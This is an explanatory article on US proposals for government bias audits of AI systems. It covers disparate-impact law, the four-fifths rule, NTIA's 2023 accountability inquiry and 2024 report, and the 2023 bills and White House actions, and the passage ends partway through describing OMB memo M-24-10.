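# Government auditing of AI systems for bias: the 2023 US proposals and the design of an audit regime

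## What a bias audit measures, and the US law behind it

In a bias audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone who did not build the system examines whether it disadvantages people because of their race, sex or another legally protected trait. The audit is modeled on the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books against published rules. AI systems now influence decisions in hiring, finance, housing and health care. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, asked the public how to hold such systems to account and named audits as one means. Members of Congress and the White House also made proposals that year. The debate took much of its vocabulary, and its one familiar numerical test, the four-fifths rule for comparing selection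 rates, from the employment discrimination law that Congress, the courts and federal agencies developed between 1964 and 1991.

### Audits and impact assessments

When the inquiry opened, NTIA noted in the Federal Register (2023) that regulators and researchers used "audit" and "assessment" "in various ways and without standard definition". According to NTIA, an assessment was often an organisation's review of its own system, meant to identify risks or outcomes, while an audit was often an outsider's review, at one point in time, of how the system performed against accepted benchmarks. But insiders or outsiders could do either, and either could be continuous. A company can therefore review its own product and truthfully say that the product has been audited.

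Distinguishing audits from impact assessments helps in judging a proposed law. An audit is an examination of an AI system against a stated standard by someone who did not build it. A company that examines its own system is doing an internal audit, even if the team doing the work had no part in building the system. An impact assessment is a company's or agency's own written review of how a system may affect people, which the law sometimes requires it to report to a regulator.

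Suppose a bank wants to use a model to decide credit card applications. In an impact assessment, the bank's staff would write down whom the model affects, what data it uses, what could go wrong and how a rejected customer might appeal. The assessment can be candid and may catch problems that no statistic would show, but it doesn't set a standard that the bank must meet. An auditor would test the model against a standard, such as a limit on how far approval rates may differ between groups, and report whether the model meets it.

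### Who builds the system, who uses it, and what it does

An AI system usually has a developer, which builds it, and a deployer, which uses it on people. An employer that screens applicants with a vendor's software is a deployer and keeps its legal duties. In *Select Issues* (May 2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, said that an employer may be responsible for a discriminatory selection procedure even if an outside vendor developed it. The employer could still be liable if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool was sound. The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors whether anyone had checked the tool for lower pass rates among protected groups.

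The split matters to an auditor because the developer and the deployer hold different evidence. The developer has the model and its training data, while the deployer knows who applied and whom it rejected. Good results for the software overall also don't guarantee good results at a given workplace, since applicants differ between employers and each employer may choose its own passing score.

The meaning of "bias" depends on what the system does. Some systems make or guide decisions about people. The EEOC's examples in hiring included résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that reject candidates who lack a stated requirement, and video-interview software that evaluates facial expressions and speech patterns. Lenders can similarly use a model to approve or refuse loans. Each applicant gets a good or bad outcome, which an auditor can count. Bias in these systems means treating someone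 worse because of a protected trait, or giving one group the good outcome less often than another without sufficient reason.

A general language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, produces text in answer to whatever a user types. Bias in such a model may mean that it describes one group in demeaning terms, gives poorer advice to a user whose name suggests a certain background, or slants its account of a public question. NTIA noted that audits of generative AI, social media and search may cover the distortion of communications, for instance through misinformation and deep fakes, as well as discrimination. Pass rates don't help measure most of these problems, because a general model has no applicants to pass or fail. But when a recruiter uses a language model to rank résumés, the model becomes part of a "selection procedure", a term that federal guidelines apply to any measure an employer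 uses as a basis for an employment decision.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who says he does not like women in the workplace and will hire a man. Few real cases are this obvious, and software can make the motive even harder to see. The ban on disparate treatment still covers a screening program designed to give women lower scores.

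Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. The company had made a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test a condition of employment. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", and that the "touchstone is business necessity". The Court added that Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, only to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

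AI screening closely resembles the Duke Power test, which also scored applicants and rejected those below a cutoff. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question for any screening device, old or new, is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but the doctrine does not apply to every use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) lists lending, housing and age discrimination in employment among the other fields where courts and agencies have applied it. Claims under the Constitution require proof of intent, as do private suits under Title VI, the statute on race and national origin in programs that take federal money. The same gap in outcomes may therefore support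 a lawsuit over a hiring tool but not one over a public university's admissions software. Some newer AI laws cover both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Colorado's legislature defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service illustrates the three steps of a disparate impact case under Title VII with the example of a stockroom owner who hires only people at least six feet tall.

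1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The height rule excludes far more women than men. A lopsided workforce is not enough by itself: in a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the specific practice behind the imbalance.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Perhaps workers have to reach the top shelves.
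3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well, such as step stools.

Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service consider such cases hard to prove, and winning one does not bring the damages that proof of disparate treatment can bring. Even the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which attacked the EEOC's version of the doctrine in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), took the same three steps from the statute. It disagreed with the EEOC about how much each side has to prove.

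A bias audit that only compares pass rates supplies evidence for the first step, though not always enough, and none for the second or third. The second step requires validation, the term psychologists who study testing use for data showing, for instance, that people with higher scores go on to do the job better. The third requires a comparison with other tools or other versions of the same one. Software differs from a height rule here because, as the EEOC observed, developing an algorithm may itself produce several alternatives of comparable effectiveness. An employer that considered a less discriminatory version during development and passed it over could therefore face liability. A tool may be lawful despite unequal pass rates because it measures something the job needs, or useless at picking good workers even if the rates are equal.

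### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The calculations in a hiring audit go back to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, but the EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

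A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 analysis of bias audits from New York City by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives a simple example. A hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and an automated tool passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, and the men's is 1 because they have the highest selection rate. The gap is wider in an example from the EEOC, where applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of 80 White applicants advance, compared with 12 of 40 Black applicants.

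| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| White applicants | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Black applicants | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC (2024) regulations, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. They generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The Black applicants' ratio of 0.5 is far below this threshold. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, a case the regulations do not cover. If the tool had passed 39 women instead of 40, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

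A single applicant can change the result, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on the four-fifths rule. The agencies never meant it as the legal test. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC called it "merely a rule of thumb", useful for drawing a first inference and prompting an employer to look further. The Congressional Research Service's summary, that EEOC regulations "generally require" a ratio under 80% in employment claims, makes the rule sound stricter than it is. Under the regulation, a ratio below 80% doesn't always indicate adverse impact, and a ratio above 80% doesn't always rule it out. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but with numbers that small the difference may be due to chance. If a large employer passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but a gap of that kind can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically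 significant and large enough to matter in practice. A good ratio among those who applied also doesn't protect an employer that discouraged women from applying.

Under the Guidelines, if a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not ask the employer to examine its separate stages. An AI screening program is often only one stage, with interviews to follow, so a skewed program could go unexamined because later stages happened to offset the skew. An auditor who tests the program alone would catch the skew but would not learn who finally got the job. Calculating adverse impact also requires knowing each applicant's race and sex, which is why, under the Guidelines, employers should keep records of both. A tool might also pass women and Asian applicants at acceptable rates overall and still reject Asian women disproportionately, a case the EEOC's guidance expressly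 covers.

The ratio does not account for whether the applicants in each group were equally qualified. Other definitions of fairness, some of which compare error rates across groups, can lead to a different conclusion about the same tool.

### Five questions for an audit regime

A government that wants to require bias audits has to turn these ideas into instructions, which means answering five questions. The first is what the auditor should test, which could be the software alone, the whole process in which recruiters use it, or the text that a language model writes. The second is what standard the auditor should use to judge the results, since the four-fifths rule is only a screen and the full legal inquiry also considers job-relatedness and alternatives.

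Another question is who conducts the audit, and whether a firm that the developer has chosen and paid counts as independent. Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. NTIA described a range from "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, to "white box" audits with substantial access to the models and processes.

Finally, a legislature can choose whether a bad result leads to a ban on the tool, a report to a regulator, or only public disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit, including impact ratios. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, the law does not set a minimum ratio.

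## The Commerce Department's 2023 inquiry and the case for required independent audits

NTIA announced its inquiry on April 11, 2023, and published the notice in the Federal Register two days later, with 34 questions and a June 12 deadline for replies. The notice was a request for comment, which federal agencies use to collect opinions and evidence before they decide anything. Unlike a proposed rule, it contained no draft requirements, and no company had to change its conduct or reply. NTIA does not regulate AI companies, so it committed only to writing a report based on the answers.

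NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the web page that introduced the inquiry, compared AI audits to financial audits, which "create trust in the accuracy of a business' financial statements". NTIA's press release, reproduced in CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), added a comparison with food and cars, which companies do not put on the market without some assurance of safety. The two comparisons lead to rather different laws. A financial auditor checks statements a company has already drawn up while the company continues trading, whereas a safety check of the kind NTIA had in mind for food and cars comes before the sale and can prevent it.

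### What NTIA asked

NTIA first asked about the purpose of audits. An auditor might verify a company's claim, check whether the company complies with a law, or measure its progress toward a voluntary goal, and the agency wanted to know whether these tasks call for different kinds of audit. As an example of verifying a claim, it cited researchers who had examined whether a hiring tool from the company Pymetrics satisfied the four-fifths rule, as the company said it did.

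In part (e) of that first question, the hardest part for supporters of voluntary schemes, NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". This matters for bias because, if the law sets no limit on how far selection rates may differ, an auditor can report an impact ratio of 0.7 but cannot say that the tool has failed.

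In Question 5, NTIA asked how audits and similar measures could help people learn how a generative model such as ChatGPT was operating inside another product, and whether the model met any standard. A software company may build such a model into a product for recruiters or landlords, and the people evaluated with that product may never know that the model is there.

The source of bias can also be hard to trace along the supply chain, the subject of question 15. A developer may train a tool on a customer's data without knowing how the customer collected it, and the customer may then use the tool for something the developer never intended. If the tool rejects too many Black applicants, the fault could lie with either company or with the combination. NTIA asked where along the chain to focus, how vendors and customers should work together on audits, and whether practices such as liability waivers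 would make audits more credible. The mention of waivers suggests that the agency recognized the legal risk a company takes when it lets someone look for discrimination in its product.

Question 16 of NTIA's request covered when audits should take place and how often. NTIA quoted researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, who had found that bias can enter with the choice of data, or even with the decision to use AI at all. An auditor who sees only the finished model comes too late to question those choices. But when an audit takes place before release, nobody yet knows how customers will use the product.

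In Question 21, NTIA asked about obstacles to getting information, both inside a company and for outside examiners, and then raised more specific problems. Trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements may block auditors' access. A new hiring tool may have no past decisions to test, and the vendor sometimes holds data that the employer under audit lacks.

### Who answered

NTIA (2023) received roughly 1,447 written comments. According to the agency's report of its conclusions, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations made up about 48% of the organisations, advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%.

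Nearly half of the individuals who commented objected to developers' use of copyrighted work to train generative models, a more common worry than bias. Discrimination was one of several harms that people feared from systems without sufficient controls, along with fraud, privacy violations and security breaches. The total of 1,447 comments is therefore a poor measure of public support for bias audits, and the detailed arguments for and against them came mostly from the organisations.

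Commenters generally agreed that requirements for a system should increase with its risk. They disagreed about what should be mandatory, and industry itself was divided. The AI developer Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) wanted a rule requiring companies to disclose the result of an outside check or state that none had been done. The US Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations thought voluntary commitments would be enough.

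### The 2024 report and its eight recommendations

NTIA published its conclusions in the *AI Accountability Policy Report* on March 27, 2024. The report describes accountability as a chain from information to independent evaluation to consequences. Information means documents, public disclosures and access to the system. Evaluators use it to test the system through audits or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Regulators, courts or customers then impose consequences.

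The developer of a résumé screener, for example, records what data it trained the model on and how the model performed for different groups. An auditor uses those records and further tests to establish whether the tool disadvantages women and why. If it does, employers may stop buying it, a regulator may investigate, or a rejected applicant may sue. Without those records, the auditor has little to work with, and the developer can ignore an audit that no one acts on. Goodman argued likewise that disclosure does not make a company accountable unless someone can act on the information.

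The eight recommendations, all addressed to the federal government, follow this chain fairly closely:

1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, including standards for certifying auditors.
2. Improve the standard information that companies disclose, for instance through "nutrition labels" for AI.
3. Work out how existing liability rules apply to AI, and supplement them as needed.
4. Pay for the people and tools that independent evaluation requires, such as test data, computing power and access for researchers.
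5. Support research on testing AI and on tracing its outputs and training material.
6. Require, as needed, independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems.
7. Build expertise that serves every sector, possibly including national registries.
8. Require government contractors and grantees to adopt sound practices for governing their AI.

Only the sixth and eighth recommendations would clearly have agencies require something of companies. The eighth covers suppliers' internal assurance, so a mandate for independent bias audits would have had to come from the sixth.

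NTIA recommended that agencies use existing or new powers to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems. It said that systems with a high risk of harming rights or safety "should in some circumstances be subject to mandatory independent evaluation and/or certification". This wording is loose enough that an agency could follow it by requiring a certificate or a red-team exercise, without ever requiring an audit. The agency would judge risk by how and where people use the system. For some systems, evaluation would begin before release and continue afterwards. According to NTIA, some agencies already had the power to impose such requirements, and others might need new authority.

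Elsewhere the agency stated the proposal more firmly. In the report's body, Goodman wrote that audits are "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and recommended that agencies require them for designated high-risk systems where they have the authority. In its press release, NTIA (2024) dropped "as needed" and said that agencies "should require independent audits". Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, told reporters that the government ought to require audits of "the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health, which would leave out most hiring and lending software, but the report's phrase "rights or safety" covers such software.

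The reach of an audit requirement therefore depended largely on who defined "high risk". Davidson said the definition would differ by sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Goodman pointed to draft guidance from the White House budget office, which listed federal agencies' uses of AI that it would presume to affect rights or safety, with exemptions depending on context. She called this a promising approach for AI systems generally.

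In recommendation 7, NTIA listed tasks that a central body "could" take on, including keeping registries of high-risk AI deployments, adverse incidents and AI system audits. If the registry of audits were public, an employer choosing between two screening tools could look up whether anyone had audited either one, and a researcher could compare audits across an industry. But NTIA offered the registry only as a possibility, which is weaker than even the qualified requirement in recommendation 6.

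Critics objected the same day. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, said that businesses should be hiring more AI developers, not "more auditors and lawyers".

### The case for making independent audits compulsory

Supporters of compulsory audits often argued from the position of the person a system harms. A rejected job applicant does not know how the software scored anyone else, and she may not know that software scored her at all. Yet a disparate-impact claim begins with a comparison between groups, and only the employer or the vendor has the records needed to make that comparison.

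The Washington research and advocacy group EPIC argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) that the law should place the burden on those who create and use the systems "rather than the millions of individuals exposed to their harmful effects". Two months later, EPIC, Accountable Tech and AI Now proposed that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". Goodman, who quoted that proposal, made a milder version of this argument. She wrote that trust depends partly on how well the people affected by a system can question it, "either themselves or through proxies", a role that auditors can fill.

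This is a strong argument for requiring someone to compare the groups, but it less clearly supports requiring an auditor. Congress could instead order employers to send their selection rates to the EEOC and have the agency's staff analyze them.

The case for outside auditors has more to do with incentives. A company that tests its hiring tool and finds a disparity must either pay to fix the tool or keep using one it knows is skewed, with a record that may help a plaintiff. It can avoid this choice by not testing, or by testing something easier. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, wrote that self-certification and similar methods are "insufficient to provide the level of protection workers, consumers, and the public deserve". It observed that a certificate generally shows only that the developer kept a promise to follow certain guidelines, which the developer or its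 industry typically wrote. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that assessments would work only if they affected "what developers care about most", and that this required government action because voluntary measures could not do it.

EPIC cited the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, who contends that vague, procedural privacy rules have let companies produce risk assessments and policies that protect them from liability and do little for consumers. EPIC feared the same would happen with AI. It asked for a standard framed "in terms of substantive anti-discrimination protections, rather than procedural measures", with investigations and reports by independent third parties. It wanted every system that makes or informs decisions about individuals to undergo yearly audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact. It also urged NTIA to use the term "disparate impact" wherever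 possible, because readers may take "bias" to imply intent, and an audit that looks for intent could miss violations of civil rights law.

EPIC gave no figures on how often companies avoid testing or hide bad results, so this part of the case rests on companies' incentives. The argument still has some value because those incentives are fairly clear, and evidence of tests that never took place is hard to find.

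Supporters also complained that nobody can compare the results of voluntary tests. Vendors can test for bias by sex or by race, use real applicants or invented résumés, and choose the measure on which their product looks best. Open MIC, a group that works with investors, warned that without mandatory standards companies can give the impression of responsible AI "without any meaningful efforts to ensure this". Some industry groups accepted that inconsistent testing was a problem. BSA, the trade association of large software companies, said that without common standards the quality of audits "will vary significantly".

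Since 2002, NIST has used common tests to measure the accuracy of many companies' facial recognition algorithms and has published the results. According to Goodman, this work identified problems that recurred across algorithms, including differences in accuracy by race or gender. A vendor testing only its own product could not have discovered that these problems were widespread. Vendors chose to submit their algorithms, however, so the example supports common tests more than it supports making them mandatory.

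Researchers who study auditing gave the supporters a fuller idea of what an audit should examine. In *Change From the Outside* (2022), which Goodman drew on, Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini wrote that audits can show whether a system falls short of expectations. These include the company's own performance targets and legal or ethical expectations, such as equal performance for different groups. In a separate paper, Raji and three co-authors asked who should have to prove that an AI product works. An audit that tests both whether a product works and whether it treats groups equally would catch a hiring tool that treats men and women alike only because it scores everyone at random.

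Supporters agreed less about whom to audit. EPIC quoted the scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who note that a vendor's repairs "would cascade down to all its clients", which is a reason to audit developers. But in answer to another question, EPIC wanted to make whoever deploys a system, such as the employer, responsible. The Center for Data Innovation also wanted to hold deployers responsible, arguing that they make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects people. NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable. This seems right for hiring software, because a vendor can correct the model for all its clients but cannot test it on each employer's applicants.

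They agreed more on timing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued that audits before deployment are not enough because they may miss how a system behaves once people are using it. EPIC's proposed yearly audits would address the same concern.

The same groups were wary of weak audits. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications, but said in answer to NTIA's question 1(e) that such mechanisms will have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its product look sound. EPIC opposed quality certificates that might lead consumers to think a system is free of risk, and said that no one should treat a successful test as a "clean bill of health".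 The proposal it published with Accountable Tech and AI Now went further, criticizing laws that rely mainly on auditing, especially when companies audit themselves or hire a contractor to do it. These groups therefore argued for audits with an independent auditor, a legal standard and a penalty for failure.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of the report, describes the financial auditing system the agency hoped to learn from. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, recognises those rules as authoritative. Managers draw up the accounts and certify them, and an independent certified professional checks the managers' claims. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,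 registers the audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. The SEC oversees that board and approves its budget.

AI auditors in 2023 had few agreed standards to work from. Goodman described a "dearth of consensus technical standards", which she expected to be worse for general-purpose models than for systems with a single use. The main international standards organisation usually takes about three years to produce a standard. Some of the hardest questions may also be unsuitable for a technical committee. CDT pointed out that whoever writes a standard for auditing bias may have to decide how much a system's performance can differ between races or sexes, if at all. Accountants also make contestable choices, but they have an authority whose choices everyone follows.

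This gap is more serious for some types of system than for others. An auditor can measure a hiring tool against Title VII and the four-fifths rule, and NTIA suggested in its 2023 notice that employment discrimination law could serve as a benchmark. But an auditor would have almost no existing standard for judging a language model that gives slightly worse advice to some users than to others.

There was also no established profession of AI auditors, and anyone could claim the title. PwC complained that when the word "audit" is used without reference to an accepted body of standards, readers can't tell how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was. Commenters told NTIA that too few people had the necessary skills, particularly for the most advanced models.

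Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, which gives them a reason to be careful. One commenter, the nonprofit ForHumanity, thought that if AI auditors were to face the same risk, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such questions would leave auditors less exposed to lawsuits over matters of judgment. But Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini had recommended "standards as guidelines, not deployment checklists", and asked for standards that cover a company's processes as well as its results. An auditor can say yes or no to whether an impact ratio is above 0.8, but needs judgment to decide whether the employer had good reason to use the tool and whether it considered a fairer one. Making AI auditors liable in the way financial auditors are may therefore narrow their audits to the part of discrimination law that is easiest to calculate.

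A financial auditor reviews statements that the law requires managers to make, but most companies that use AI have no duty to state anything about bias, so an auditor may have no claim to check. PwC proposed that managers first declare that their system complies with a recognised standard, and that an outsider then check the declaration.

Supporters reply that accounting did not start out with these institutions either. "Just as financial accountability required policy and governance to develop," NTIA wrote when it opened the inquiry, "so too will AI system accountability." PwC called the financial reporting system "a child of crisis". The stock market crash of 1929 led to the first requirements for audits of public companies, and the collapse of Enron and other companies in the early 2000s led to stricter ones. According to NTIA's account, Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934,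 the SEC has recognised the Financial Accounting Standards Board only since 1973, and the oversight board dates from a 2002 law. Congress therefore required audits almost seventy years before all the present institutions were in place.

The reply answers the claim that standards must always come first, but it has limits. Accountancy was already a licensed profession when Congress mandated audits in the 1930s, so qualified people were available to do them. Enron is also an awkward example for supporters, because it had an auditor, working under a legal requirement and within a profession that had standards, and Congress still concluded that someone had to supervise the auditors. PwC would also gain from a mandate, because it sells audits. The history suggests that a government can require audits before the standards are complete, provided that it expects early audits to be uneven and sets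 up supervision of the auditors at the same time.

Besides financial auditing, NTIA named another possible model in the Federal Register, the reports that companies commission on their environmental and social conduct. Standards for those reports are "quite diverse", and NTIA predicted that AI accountability would be similarly mixed, at least in the near term. It also acknowledged the concern that a narrow audit can create a "false sense" of assurance. By 2024 the agency was relaying commenters' specific suggestions for borrowing from finance. One was an oversight board to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another would have public companies that develop or use AI review their internal controls every year, with an auditor attesting to the review.

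### After January 2025

The report was not binding, so it could take effect only if agencies used their powers or Congress granted new ones. Recommendation 6 was still only a recommendation when the Biden administration left office ten months later. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The revocation did not affect the report itself, but it removed some of the means of carrying it out. NTIA had expected NIST's work under that order to supply guidance on testing and evaluation, which recommendation 1 treated as a basis for audit guidelines. The report had also called for more support for the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

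## The 2023 bills and White House actions: self-assessment, licensing and public testing

NTIA could only recommend audits, but Congress could require them by law, and the president could set rules for federal agencies without waiting for Congress. Between July and November 2023, members of Congress proposed two bills and outlined a third, while the White House collected voluntary promises from AI developers, supported a public test of chatbots and issued an executive order. All involved examining AI systems, but only the outline, by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, provided for audits by an independent body.

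| Plan | Who examines the system | Limit on bias | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | The company | None | The company must try to reduce serious harm |
| Executive Order 14110 and memo M-24-10 | The federal agency that uses it | No unmitigated risk of unlawful discrimination | The agency fixes the system or stops using it |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | A new oversight body | None stated | Refusal of a license, or a lawsuit |
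| Thune–Klobuchar bill | The company | None for hiring or lending | Fines for failing to report or comply |
| DEF CON event | Volunteers | None | Developers receive the data |

### Self-assessment reported to the Federal Trade Commission

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act on September 21, 2023, after earlier versions in 2019 and 2022. Companies would have had to write impact assessments of the automated systems they use for "critical decisions" and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Critical decisions are those that significantly affect a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, credit, education and health care, or the cost of those things. The 2023 bill defines an automated system as any computation whose result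 "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", so both a simple scoring formula and a language model would count.

The bill exempts most small businesses. It covers a company that uses such a system if the company takes in more than $50 million a year on average, has an equity value above $250 million, or handles identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to build or run automated systems. For vendors that supply those companies, the financial thresholds are a tenth as high. The bill applies only to companies within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks. A bank that used a model to approve credit cards would not have to assess it, but a large online lender that isn't a bank would.

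An assessment would begin by describing the process that the software replaces and that process's known failings, so that a reader could compare a résumé screener, for example, with the recruiters it replaced. The company would then test how well the system performs in trials and in use. It would check whether performance differed by race, sex, age, religion, disability or veteran status, and for several other groups and combinations of groups. It would also record where the system's data came from, whether people can appeal, and whom the company consulted. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one example of how a company might consult people.

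A company that found a serious harm and left it in place would have to write down its reasons, including the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" involved and why no other means would serve it. This requirement resembles the second and third steps of a disparate-impact case, so the assessments might have contained evidence that a comparison of selection rates can't provide.

Suppose a retail chain with $60 million in yearly revenue buys a résumé screener. Under the bill, the chain would send the FTC a summary report before using the tool and every year afterwards. If women passed at 70% of the men's rate, the chain would have to report the difference and, if the harm were serious enough, try to reduce it. But the bill has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the chain itself describes what it considers successful performance. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue the chain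 for skipping the assessment or for not trying to address a serious harm. They could not sue under the bill merely because the impact ratio was 0.7, which would remain a matter for Title VII.

Companies could also have easily avoided the comparison between groups. The bill required it only for characteristics on which they had information, and a company could record that it had found the comparison infeasible because the data were "too sensitive to collect, infer, or store". An employer that never asked applicants about race could in principle have complied without learning anything about racial bias. The bill allowed companies to estimate group membership from proxies such as ZIP codes but did not require them to.

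The full assessment would stay with the company. The FTC would publish yearly trends without naming companies and keep a public repository showing which companies use automated systems for which decisions. The required entries include data sources, types of metrics and a link for contesting a decision, but not the results for different groups. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that an employer used a screening tool but not how women fared with it.

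The sponsors argued that the public first needs to know where companies have automated critical decisions. According to the Office of Senator Wyden's summary of the bill, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), neither consumers nor regulators have much insight into this. The summary contrasts the bill's "targeted response" with plans for new agencies and "burdensome licensing regimes". It also cites a system that denied patients pain medication because it had counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. Booker's examples in the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) were closer to discrimination and included hospital software that understated the health needs of Black patients.

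The pet prescriptions make a good case for compulsory self-assessment, because no company gains from such a mistake and its own staff could find it without an auditor. But a company has a reason not to look hard for a disparity that is expensive to fix. The bill's answer to this was 75 additional FTC staff, who would also have had to help write the rules and run the repository. EPIC and CDT still endorsed the bill, although EPIC had asked NTIA three months earlier for yearly independent audits. A group can reasonably want both, but the endorsement shows that some supporters of audits were willing to accept much less.

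The bill would have given the FTC two years to write rules, which would have taken effect two years later, so companies might not have had to comply until late 2027 even if Congress had passed it at once. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Wyden reintroduced it in the Senate on June 25, 2025, and Clarke followed in the House on September 19. The Office of Congresswoman Clarke (2025) again described it as a bill for transparency and accountability in decisions on housing, jobs, credit and education. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), still listed the Senate version as pending before the Commerce Committee in September 2026. LegiScan lists 31 sponsors of the House version, all Democrats, in a chamber with a Republican majority. Both versions will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

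Clarke also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* that December. Senator Edward Markey's 2024 version proposed that developers hire an independent auditor whenever a preliminary check found that harm was plausible. That proposal is much closer to a compulsory bias audit than the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

### Rules for the government's own systems

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Under its best-known testing requirement, companies building the most advanced AI systems had to report the results of red-teaming tests to the government (ITPro Today, *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*). That requirement mainly addressed threats to national security and public safety. For bias, the more important part of the order was an instruction to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White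 House budget office, to set minimum practices for federal agencies that use AI.

OMB issued them as memo M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, the day after NTIA published its report. The memo covered systems that affect people's rights or safety. It listed uses that OMB presumed to affect rights, including screening job applicants and tenants and deciding who gets government benefits. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to follow the minimum practices for each covered system or stop using it.

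For systems that affect rights, the practices included a fairly specific test for bias:

1. The agency checked whether the system used data on protected traits such as race or age, or other data that could stand in for them.
2. It tested the system in realistic conditions for significant differences in performance between demographic groups.
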